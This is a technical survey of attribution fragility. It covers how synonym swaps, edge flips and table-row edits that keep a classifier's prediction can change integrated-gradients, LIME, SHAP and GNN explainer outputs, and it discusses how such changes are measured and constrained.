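# Attribution fragility in text, graph and tabular models under discrete perturbations

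## What is a fragile attribution, and how is the change measured?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or good or bad risk for a loan applicant. It computes a number for each class, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In a neural network with millions of parameters, these numbers don't explain the prediction, and feature attribution is a common way to explain it afterwards. An attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The parts are words or pieces of words (tokens) in a sentence, columns in a table row, and nodes and edges in a graph. Attribution methods for graphs, known as GNN explainers, often return a small subgraph instead of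 a full list.

An attribution is fragile if a small change to the input changes it greatly but leaves the predicted class the same. The idea came from work on image classifiers. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI 2019) gives the example of a clinician who uses an attribution to decide where to look on a tissue image. If a second image looks the same and has the same diagnosis, but its high scores are in a quite different region, the clinician cannot tell which region matters, even though the classifier may be right about both images.

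### How the common methods assign scores

Gradient saliency scores each part of the input by the slope of the predicted class's score, so a part gets a high value if a tiny change to it would change that score a lot. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so for text the method takes the slope for each number in a word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word, and adds up the absolute slopes. Its known weakness is saturation, where an important word can get a value near zero because the class score has levelled off.

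Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up slopes along a straight path from a blank input, the baseline $b$, to the real input $x$. With $f$ for the score of the predicted class, part $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The values add up exactly to $f(x)-f(b)$. In practice, programs replace the integral with a sum over some tens of steps. The values depend on the baseline, and two baselines can give different answers without either being a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each feature receives one half from the baseline (0, 0), but from (1, 0) the first feature receives nothing and the second receives everything.

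A model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction. A transformer, the usual architecture for language, computes its internal representation of each token as a weighted average over the other tokens, and one can read these weights as attribution scores. A standard BERT model (Google's 2018 language model) has 144 separate sets of them, and researchers dispute whether they explain a prediction at all.

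LIME does not need access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. Because LIME generates the copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different scores, which complicates any attack on it.

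SHAP scores features using the Shapley value from game theory. If features are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the prediction when $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to evaluate, so programs usually sample them (KernelSHAP) or use the structure of decision trees to compute an exact answer (TreeSHAP). They must also choose values for the features that are still hidden, and commonly take them from a set of reference rows called the background data.

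The methods compute different things, so they often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two methods' explanations of the same prediction. Fragility is instead disagreement between one method's explanations of two nearly identical inputs, with the method's settings fixed.

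### The formal definition

Write $A(x)$ for the attribution of input $x$, $D$ for some measure of the distance between two attributions, and $N(x)$ for the set of inputs that count as small changes to $x$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'\in N(x)} D\big(A(x),A(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x')=\arg\max_c f_c(x),$$

where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. The constraint on the right makes $x'$ a prediction-preserving perturbation. For images, Ghorbani and colleagues let $N(x)$ be all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, and Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, carried the problem over to text, with $N(x)$ as the set of sentences that an attacker can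 reach by replacing a limited share of the words. The limit is the perturbation budget, and the replacements on offer at one position are the candidate set.

No text attack computes the largest possible change in attribution. If an attack may swap up to four words in a 45-word news story, with 15 candidates for each word (the number Ivankay and colleagues used), there are about 7.5 billion versions with exactly four words changed, and each would need its own attribution. Attacks therefore try a small fraction of them, usually changing one word at a time. The change an attack finds is a lower bound on the largest possible change, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that an attribution is stable.

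The definition also gives a degree of change rather than a yes-or-no answer. An attack on a prediction has a natural end point, when the class flips, but *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on explanations have none. Researchers must either report the average change at a given budget or choose their own similarity threshold below which two explanations count as different.

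A more serious problem is that the constraint fixes the predicted class but not the score. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick" over several steps. The predicted class is negative throughout, but its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.57. It would be odd to require the explanation to stay the same when the classifier has become so much less certain. For integrated gradients, some change is unavoidable because the values must add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. When the score drops, their total drops too, though their order need not change.

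In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the score of the predicted class differs by no more than a set amount $\delta$. They also average over similar inputs instead of taking the worst case. All their experiments are on images, and they deliberately set $\delta$ high, so in practice the main requirement is still that the predicted class stays the same. The stricter condition is easy to state for text and tables too, but the attack papers on text from 2021 and 2022 required only that the class stay the same.

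Another repair accounts for how much the input changed. Two attacks may disturb an attribution equally, one with a natural synonym and the other with a word that makes nonsense of the sentence. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, divide the attribution distance by the distance between the two texts and take the largest ratio found as the measure of fragility. In their example, "press the delete key", changing "press" to "hit" lowers the correlation between the old and new attributions to −0.05 and gives a ratio of 30. An older attack changes "press" to "newspaper", which leaves the correlation at 0.6 and gives a ratio of 1.1. The measure ranks the two attacks sensibly, but for good synonyms the ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the text distance, because that distance is close to zero. Reducing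 it from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the ratio.

### What the attacker may change

In these attacks, the attacker changes only the input to be explained. The classifier, its training data, the attribution method and the method's settings stay fixed. Attacks that poison the training data, retrain or replace the model, or tamper with SHAP's background data are a separate family. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys both families.

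Attackers differ in what they know. Ghorbani and colleagues had full access to the network and followed the gradient of the attribution, pixel by pixel. *Fooling Explanations*, by Ivankay and colleagues, assumes that the attacker can only submit a text and see the class scores and the attribution. It allows only word replacements, because inserting or deleting a word would change the length of the text, and the two lists of attribution scores would not line up. An attacker who cannot query the target may still build the input against another model and hope that the effect carries over, which is known as transfer.

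The "attacker" is partly a device for finding the worst case. Ghorbani and colleagues mention that measurement error can also cause such changes, and so can a user who rephrases a complaint. A random control tests whether ordinary changes do comparable damage by making the same kind and number of changes without a search. Ghorbani and colleagues shifted every pixel up or down at random, and Ivankay and colleagues replaced random words with random synonyms. Without this control, it is unclear whether a drop in similarity is due to the attack's search or would follow from any edit.

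### Measuring the change

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. It is 1 when one list is a rising straight-line function of the other, −1 when it is a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Large scores dominate it. If the scores of four words go from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (40, 3, 2, 1), their order stays the same but the Pearson correlation drops to 0.80.

Rank correlations depend only on the order of the items. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties, it equals $1-6\sum d_i^2/\big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the number of places item $i$ has moved and $n$ is the number of items. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of items that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored items that the two lists have in common.

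Suppose a word swap changes the scores of four words from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (3, 4, 1, 2). The top two words trade places, as do the bottom two. Each word moves one place, so Spearman's correlation is $1-6\cdot4/(4\cdot15)=0.6$. Of the six pairs of words, four keep their order and two reverse, so Kendall's correlation is $(4-2)/6=0.33$. The table compares these values with the average for two unrelated orderings of four words.

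| Measure | After the swap | Two unrelated orderings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.60 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.60 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0% | 25% |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 50% |
| Top-3 overlap | 67% | 75% |

Depending on the standard measure used, one could call this attribution perfectly stable, moderately disturbed or completely changed. The chance levels in the right-hand column also affect how to read the scores. The overlap expected by chance equals the share of words selected, so a top-50% overlap of 60% is only slightly better than chance, whereas a rank correlation of 0.6 is well above its chance level of 0.

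Ranks and top-k sets are usually justified by how people read explanations. Ivankay and colleagues argue in the paper on transformers that users attend to which words come first and pay little attention to the rest. This supports top-k overlap more than rank correlation, which gives a reshuffle among dozens of words with scores near zero the same weight as one at the top. Kiourti and colleagues repeat the criticism that both kinds of measure can penalise harmless changes. Even so, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) defines the robustness of an explanation as Spearman's correlation between the explanations of neighbouring points.

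Papers also use the same names for different calculations. Sinha and colleagues set every negative Spearman value to zero before averaging, so two sentences with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 average 0.25 in their tables and would average 0 elsewhere. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses "Kendall's rank correlation" for the share of pairs that keep their order, without subtracting the share that reverse it. On the four-word example that gives 0.67, twice the usual figure. The formula that Burger and colleagues print under Kendall's name counts the positions at which two ranked lists hold different words. All four positions differ in the example, so the two lists would have no similarity. "Kendall" values from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking the formulas.

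Experiments by Burger and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. They used LIME to explain DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on short descriptions of medical symptoms. In one description, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" remained the top word by a wide margin, but several words below it changed rank. Nine measures of similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 (their Kendall measure) to 0.90 (a weighted form of the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both).

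They then ran the same attack on batches of 50 texts, using each measure in turn to steer the search and judge the result. The classifier and the explanation method stayed the same. They counted an attack as successful if similarity fell to 50%. On the symptom descriptions, the attack succeeded on 100% of texts under their Kendall measure, 98% under the plain Jaccard index and 92% under Spearman's footrule, which adds up how far each word has moved. The rate was between 8% and 24% under rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every depth and gives the top more weight, depending on how steep the weighting was. Under weighted Jaccard it was 2%.

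Part of the gap has a cause specific to text. When "puked" replaces "vomit", a measure that matches words by spelling counts one word as lost and another as gained, even if the replacement has exactly the score and rank of the original. Ivankay and colleagues avoid this by comparing scores position by position, which is possible because their attacks only replace words. Burger and colleagues instead gave synonyms partial credit, based on how close the two words are in a standard set of word vectors. At the same 50% threshold, this cut the success rate on the symptom descriptions from 98% to 8% for Jaccard and from 92% to zero for the footrule. The correction is probably too generous, since word vectors assign some similarity even to unrelated words (Burger and colleagues give "good" and "frog" as a likely case). Still, the size of the drop shows that the original success rates largely reflected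 the attacker's own substitutions.

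## What counts as a small change to a sentence, a graph or a table row?

Attacks on image attributions, such as the one by Ghorbani and colleagues, move all the pixels a little at a time along a gradient. This works because almost any point along the way is also an image. If a pixel ends up with a brightness of 118.4, rounding it to 118 makes no visible difference.

A sentence has no such intermediate points. An attacker can compute a gradient for a word's embedding, but a short step away from the embedding of "film" ends at a point that belongs to no word, and the nearest word is usually still "film". A step long enough to reach "movie" is no longer small, and the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide that far away. Likewise, an edge in a graph is either present or absent, and a loan applicant in a table either rents or owns a home.

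A small change to a sentence, a graph or a table row has to be one that keeps the input valid and its meaning nearly the same. For images, a small change is usually one that people don't notice, but people can notice any change to a text or a table row if they compare the two versions. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) make this point about text in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. No program can directly check that an input is valid and has kept its meaning, so researchers use rules that stand in for that check.

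### Searching, or relaxing and rounding

Suppose an attacker may replace three words in a 20-word sentence and has 15 candidates for each. There are $\binom{20}{3}=1{,}140$ ways to choose the positions and $15^3=3{,}375$ ways to fill them, which gives 3,847,500 sentences. A graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs of nodes. An attacker can flip any pair, deleting the edge if there is one and adding it if there isn't, so two flips give $\binom{4950}{2}=12{,}248{,}775$ graphs. Table rows allow fewer changes. German Credit, a standard data set of 1,000 loan applicants, has 15 categorical columns with 58 possible values in total, so changing one of these values in a row gives 43 possible new rows.

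| Number of changes | 20-word sentence, 15 candidates per word | 100-node graph | German Credit row, categories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 4,950 | 43 |
| 2 | 42,750 | 12,248,775 | at most 862 |
| 3 | 3,847,500 | 20,202,312,900 | at most 10,718 |

At a tenth of a second per attribution, an attacker would need four and a half days to try every set of three swaps in one sentence and two weeks to try every pair of flips in one graph. Trying every pair of category changes in one table row would take only a minute and a half.

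Text attacks avoid this much computation by using greedy search. They rank the words, then go through them in order, trying every candidate replacement for one word and keeping the best before moving to the next. In *Fooling Explanations*, Ivankay and colleagues compute one attribution per word for the ranking and at most 15 per word for the search, so a 20-word sentence needs about 320 attributions instead of 3.8 million. However, greedy search can miss two swaps that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

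Morris and colleagues compared greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered sentences and recombines the best ones, in attacks on predictions. Against BERT on film-review sentences, with the same filters on the swaps, greedy search flipped the prediction for 91.1% of texts with an average of 77 queries to the model. The genetic algorithm flipped 95.0% with 3,226 queries. The gap could be larger for attributions, where a longer search can keep finding larger changes.

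The other strategy is to relax the problem by replacing each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1, using gradients to adjust those numbers, and rounding at the end. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) attack GNN explainers this way in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*. Their program gives each pair of nodes a weight, adjusts the weights by gradient, and takes the pairs with the highest weights as candidates for deletion and addition. With a budget of two flips, it builds three graphs (two deletions, two additions, or one of each), discards any that break a constraint, runs the explainer on the rest, and keeps the graph whose explanation changed most. The result is always valid because the program checks real graphs at the end, but it may not be the best one, since the best fractional weights need not lie near the best set of whole edges.

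Li and colleagues also prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the graphs grow. Their proof constructs a special case equivalent to the knapsack problem. Each possible new edge is an item whose value is the number of edges it pushes out of the explanation and whose weight is how far it moves the classifier towards a different class. The attacker wants the most value without changing the prediction. The proof removes the limit on the number of edge flips, though, so it has little bearing on an attack with a budget of two, where an attacker with enough time could check all 12 million graphs.

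For tables, Mathov and colleagues relax the problem by mapping each row into a continuous space, training a substitute classifier there, attacking that classifier and mapping the result back to a valid row. Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), who describe this method in *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, object that it takes a lot of effort.

### Sentences

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on altered text into four kinds. The new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not make a reader suspect tampering. They illustrate the last with a line of Shakespeare containing "gonna", which keeps the meaning but which no reader would accept as genuine. Attacks on explanations took most of their filters from TextFooler, an attack on predictions introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019).

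**Choosing replacement words.** Ordinary word vectors lie close together when the words occur in similar contexts, as opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" often do. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) corrects this by adjusting existing vectors with lists of synonym and antonym pairs. It pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, while keeping the rest of the space roughly as it was. The candidate replacements for a word are those whose corrected vectors lie nearest to its own. This filter is meant to preserve meaning but can fail, because each word has a single vector for all its senses and names have neighbours too. In one headline that Ivankay and colleagues print, "rumsfeld" becomes "clinton".

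A language model can supply the candidates instead, as in the later paper on transformers by Ivankay and colleagues. Usually, a word is hidden and the candidates are the words the model ranks as most likely to fill the gap. These fit the surrounding sentence better, but they may not be synonyms. For example, "the film was" can continue with "dull" as easily as with "brilliant". This approach therefore relies more on a separate check of similarity.

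**Part of speech.** The second filter keeps only candidates of the same word class, so that a noun replaces a noun. This should keep the sentence grammatical, but a plural noun can still replace a singular one. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts before and after two synonym attacks. Cases of "a" before a plural word rose from 20 to 294, and wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328. The filter also depends on a program that labels word classes, which can make mistakes. In the film reviews that Ivankay and colleagues attacked, the most frequent swap was "movie" to "cinematographic", an adjective in place of a noun.

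**Stop words.** Words such as "the", "when" and "none" are left unchanged, because replacing them would often break the syntax or reverse the meaning. This also reduces the search. If ten of the 20 words in the earlier example are stop words, the number of sentences with three swaps falls from 3.8 million to 405,000. Sinha and colleagues also forbid changing the same word twice. Otherwise an attack could replace a word with its neighbour, then with the neighbour's neighbour, and end up far from the original word.

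**Sentence similarity.** The filters so far check one word at a time, but others compare whole sentences. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two such vectors (1 if they point the same way) measures how alike the sentences are. TextFooler accepts a word swap only if this similarity stays above a threshold. The published algorithm compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so several small changes can add up to a large one. Encoder scores are also an imperfect measure of similarity. Morris and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice, and a standard benchmark of sentence similarity.

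**Fluency and grammar.** Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, in these papers usually GPT-2 (OpenAI's model from 2019). For words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

Clumsy substitutions raise a sentence's perplexity, but perplexity measures only fluency, since "a good film" and "a bad film" are about equally predictable. Grammar checkers count errors by rule and also don't detect changes in meaning.

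Some attacks enforce these filters during the search. Others only report the values afterwards, so a sentence that would fail the filters still counts as a success. The two main attacks on text attributions differ in this respect.

| Filter | Sinha and colleagues (2021) | Ivankay and colleagues (*Fooling Explanations*, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 50 nearest, within a distance limit | 15 nearest |
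| Same part of speech | enforced | enforced |
| Stop words unchanged | enforced | enforced |
| Sentence similarity | enforced | reported afterwards |
| Perplexity | reported afterwards | reported afterwards |
| Grammar errors | reported afterwards | not reported |
| Share of words changed | at most 50% | at most 40% |

Even an enforced filter can be weak. Sinha and colleagues set their limit on sentence similarity at 0.5, which they call a maximum, though they presumably mean a minimum. Ivankay and colleagues report that similarity stayed above 0.7 in most cases. Morris and colleagues asked people to judge altered texts and found that the thresholds had to be 0.98 for sentences and 0.9 for single words before the judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. TextFooler had used 0.5 for words. The gap between the sentence figures is wide, though they may not be strictly comparable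 because different encoders produce different scales.

Whether an attack works can depend on the choice of threshold. When Morris and colleagues applied stricter limits and a grammar checker to TextFooler, its success rate against BERT on film-review sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing only the word-vector limit raised the rate to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. These attacks targeted predictions rather than attributions, but the results give reason to suspect that measured attribution fragility also partly reflects how loosely the attacker defined a synonym.

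A cap on the share of words swapped is the simplest part of the budget, but the percentage depends on what one counts. Sinha and colleagues swap three words in the four-word example "a sometimes tedious film". That is 75% of its words, but 43% of the seven tokens that the model receives, which include a full stop and two markers for the beginning and end of the text. The effect of a cap also depends on the length of the text. A cap of 10% of words allows one swap in a ten-word sentence but can allow dozens in a news article.

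Misspellings need a different rule, since a misspelt word usually has no vector and no part of speech. The common measure is edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. If the limit on this distance is low, the reader should be able to recover the original word.

What counts as a small change also depends on the language. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, adapted TextFooler to Ukrainian, where nouns and adjectives change their endings with case, number and gender. They had to adjust a 15,000-entry synonym dictionary so that it produced the right word forms, and they had to restrict the language model to valid inflections. Without those steps, an attack would mostly measure how classifiers react to ungrammatical text.

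### Graphs

The natural unit of change in a graph is one edge flip, and the budget is the number of flips. By default, Li and colleagues use two flips for Reddit discussion graphs, which have 152 edges on average, and ten for a network of Amazon products, where the average is 126,036. These budgets are 1.3% and 0.008% of the edges. The second percentage greatly understates the strength of the attack, because a GNN typically bases its prediction for a node on the part of the graph within two or three steps of it, and ten flips there matter far more than ten scattered across the network.

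Edge additions and deletions differ in how many are possible and in how easily an attacker can make them. A 100-node graph with 200 edges allows 200 deletions and 4,750 additions, so flipping a random pair of nodes adds an edge 96% of the time. The random control that Li and colleagues use picks pairs this way, so in a sparse graph it consists almost entirely of additions, whereas their attack tries every split between additions and deletions. Li and colleagues give the example of a malicious social media account that connects itself to ordinary users. Cutting a link between two other users would be much harder.

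Deleting the edges that make up an explanation trivially changes it completely, because the explainer can no longer return them. Li and colleagues rule this out by requiring every edge of the original explanatory subgraph to remain in the altered graph. The attacks on text have no such rule and may replace the highest-scoring word, so part of the measured change may come from that word's absence.

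A further condition concerns the degree distribution. A node's degree is the number of its edges, and in many networks the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$, a power law. Li and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from the degrees $d_i$ of the nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ edges,

$$\alpha = 1+n\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\Big]^{-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of such nodes. They do this for the original graph $G$, the altered graph $\tilde G$ and the two sets of degrees pooled together. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of each set under its own power law, the test statistic is

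$$\Lambda = -2\,\ell(G\cup\tilde G)+2\,\ell(G)+2\,\ell(\tilde G).$$

$\Lambda$ is near zero when one power law describes the degrees of both graphs as well as two do. Li and colleagues accept an altered graph only if $\Lambda<0.000157$, which they describe as more than 99% structural similarity. More exactly, $\Lambda$ would fall below this value only 1% of the time if the two sets of degrees were independent samples from the same power law. The test is strict, but it checks only the degrees. Suppose an attacker moves one end of an edge from a node with four edges to a node with three. The first node now has three edges and the second has four, so the list of degrees is unchanged and $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, wherever the two nodes are in the graph. The test also assumes that the degrees follow a power law, but one of their data sets starts from a balanced binary tree, whose degrees don't.

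Deleting the only edge between two parts of a graph disconnects it, even though the degree distribution may hardly change. A program can quickly test whether a graph is still connected, but this test isn't among the four conditions in Li and colleagues, which are the protected explanation, the flip budget, the degree test and an unchanged correct prediction.

Chemical validity is not required either, although one of the data sets, MUTAG, consists of 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. The nodes of a molecular graph are atoms and the edges are bonds. A neutral carbon atom forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one, and a double bond counts twice. Adding an edge to a carbon atom that already has four bonds gives a molecule that cannot exist. Deleting an edge leaves unfilled bonds or, if hydrogen atoms fill the gaps, gives a different compound, which may affect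 bacteria differently. It's therefore hard to call any single edge flip in a small molecule a small change. Results on MUTAG show how an explainer reacts to altered graphs, but we would need to check those graphs against valence rules to know how many are possible molecules.

### Table rows

Of the three data types, numerical table columns are the most like pixels, because a slightly higher income is still an income. But unlike pixels, columns don't all share one scale. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) also note in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that most people can tell whether a picture of a cat has been altered, but it takes an expert to judge a loan application. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) turn such considerations into seven properties of imperceptibility, four with a formula and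 three judged case by case.

| Property | What it requires | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The row moves only a short distance | Sum of the changes, straight-line distance, or largest single change |
| Sparsity | Few columns change | Number of changed columns |
| Deviation | The row still fits the data | Mahalanobis distance |
| Sensitivity | Columns that vary little barely move | Sum of the changes, each divided by the column's standard deviation |
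| Immutability | Fixed attributes, such as date of birth, stay the same | Case by case |
| Feasibility | Values stay realistic (no age of 200) | Case by case |
| Interdependency | Related columns change together | Case by case |

The sensitivity measure accounts for scale by expressing each change in standard deviations. Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and incomes have one of 20,000 dollars, and an attacker adds 5 years to a person's age and 1,000 dollars to their income. In raw units, the income accounts for almost all of the change. In standard deviations, the age changes by 0.5 and the income by 0.05, which is much closer to how a bank clerk would judge the change.

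The Mahalanobis distance also allows for correlation between columns. For a change $\delta$ and the covariance matrix $V$ of the data, it is $\sqrt{\delta V^{-1}\delta^{T}}$. Take two columns in standard units with a correlation of 0.9, such as height and arm length. If both go up by 1, the distance is 1.03. If one goes up by 1 and the other goes down by 1, it is 4.47, although the straight-line distance is the same in both cases. He and colleagues measure the distance between the old row and the new one, which is a weakness because a row that moves from the edge of the data towards the middle gets the same value as one that moves out by the same amount. The formula therefore doesn't really test whether the new row is unusual.

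Categories need an encoding before a distance between them makes sense. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 would create an order that doesn't exist, so He and colleagues use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. Every swap then has the same length, so "single" is as far from "married" as from "widowed". Gradient attacks can fail to change a category under this encoding. Two of the attacks that He and colleagues tested can move each encoded column by at most 0.3, so (1, 0, 0) can become (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which is not a category, and the nearest valid row is the original. On an income data set with four numerical and eight categorical columns, these two attacks changed about 3.7 columns on average, roughly what one would expect if they changed only the numerical ones.

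Whole-number columns have a milder form of the same problem, since a change of 0.3 in the number of children rounds to no change. Ballet and colleagues say an attack should round such values and keep every column within natural limits. In their experiments, they clip each column to the range seen in the data, but they treat whole numbers as continuous and drop unordered categories.

Links between columns are the hardest to check automatically. A row with an age of 70 and the age group "young adult" is invalid even though each value is valid on its own. Gressel and colleagues study phishing websites, where the attacker edits the page and the column values change as a result. Adding links and images also adds text, so the attacker cannot set these columns independently. Their attack had an average success rate of 94% when it could edit the columns freely. On real, working pages the rate was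 much lower, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 13% in the abstract and 52% in the introduction. Gressel and colleagues use "feasibility" to mean that the attacker can change a value, which He and colleagues discuss under immutability.

He, Ballet, Gressel and their colleagues were all concerned with attacks on predictions, and some of their choices don't carry over to attributions. Three of the five attacks that He and colleagues tested look for the smallest change that flips the class, a goal that has no equivalent for attributions. He and colleagues also left out tree-based classifiers such as XGBoost because they provide no gradients. But these classifiers are among the strongest models for tables, and attacks on their TreeSHAP attributions have to rely on search.

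Ballet and colleagues weight each column's change by the column's importance, because they expect an expert to check income closely and the number of pets hardly at all. Gressel and colleagues disagree that attackers should stick to the less important columns. The weighting is also awkward for attributions, because the person reading the row also sees the attribution, which directs their attention. If an attack makes the number of pets look decisive, the reader will look there first, and a change that the old weights counted as imperceptible becomes conspicuous.

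## How do synonym swaps change token attributions?

In an example from Ivankay and colleagues, replacing two words in a film review changed "Friday-night excitement and milla power" to "friday-night arousal and milla wattage". The correlation between the integrated-gradients scores before and after the swap was only 0.18. The predicted probability of the positive class was 0.99 both times, so a loss of confidence cannot explain the difference. It is harder to say how large such changes are on average, and how much of the change any synonym would have caused.

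### One search, four versions

Four attacks from 2021 and 2022 address these questions. Sinha and colleagues introduced ExplainFooler. Ivankay and colleagues built TextExplanationFooler, then TransformerExplanationAttack for transformers. In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a fourth attack against five attribution methods.

All four use greedy search in two steps. The attack first ranks the words by the effect of removing or blanking out each one, from largest to smallest. Then, at each word, it discards the candidate replacements that change the predicted class and keeps the one that moves the attribution furthest from that of the original text. Earlier swaps stay in place, and the search continues until the budget runs out.

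The attacks differ in how they fill in these steps.

| Attack | Ranks words by | Candidates | Distance the search maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainFooler | Change in the prediction when the word is absent | 50 nearest word vectors | Straight-line (L2) distance, or shift in the scores' centre of mass |
| TextExplanationFooler | Change in the attribution when the word is blank | 15 nearest word vectors | One minus Pearson correlation, halved |
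| TransformerExplanationAttack | Change in the attribution when the word is blank | 15 suggestions from a masked language model | One minus Pearson correlation, halved |
| Yang and colleagues | Drop in the class probability when the word is blank | Words with the same elements of meaning in a dictionary | Number of words that change rank, or loss of overlap in the top words |

TextExplanationFooler keeps a swap only if it moves the attribution further from the original than any earlier version did, so the distance never falls during the search. ExplainFooler instead saves the best version it finds for each number of swaps, even if a version with fewer swaps had a larger distance. In one of its examples on RoBERTa (a 2019 model with the same design as BERT but better training), the distance for the sentence "it's slow very, very slow" is 0.78 after one swap and 0.31 after three.

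The choice of distance affects which swaps the search prefers. ExplainFooler's centre of mass is the average position of the tokens, weighted by their scores. With $a_t$ for the score of the token at position $t$, counting from zero, it is

$$\mathrm{LOM}=\frac{\sum_{t} t\,a_t}{\sum_{t} a_t}.$$

Suppose the original scores of four words are (4, 3, 2, 1), which puts the centre of mass at position 1. The table shows the three distances between these scores and some possible new ones.

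| New scores | L2 distance | Shift in centre of mass | Halved Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, 1, 0.5) | 2.74 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4, 1, 2) | 2.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| (5, 1, 3, 1) | 2.45 | 0 | 0.16 |

L2 gives the highest value to the first row, where every score has halved and the explanation looks the same to a reader. With integrated gradients, all scores can shrink together when a swap lowers the class score, so an L2 search may use part of its budget to make the classifier less certain. The centre of mass doesn't detect the change in the third row, where the second word drops from second place to joint last. It can also fall outside the sentence when some scores are negative, as they often are with integrated gradients. For example, scores of (2, −1, −0.9) add up to 0.1, which would put the centre of a three-word sentence at position −28. Pearson correlation doesn't have these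 two problems.

### ExplainFooler and its random control

Sinha and colleagues attacked DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers on three data sets: SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), AG News (short news stories on four topics) and IMDB (long film reviews). For integrated gradients, they used the first 500 texts of each data set, with 50 steps between the baseline and the input. They discarded sentences of one or two words, where a single swap can greatly change the rank correlation.

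Their random control draws from the same pool of altered texts as the attack, all of which pass the filters and keep the predicted class, but it picks without using the attribution. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the original and new scores when the search maximises L2 distance.

| Data set and model | Under 10% of words changed: attack | Under 10%: random | 40–50% of words changed: attack | 40–50%: random |
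|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| AG News, DistilBERT | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

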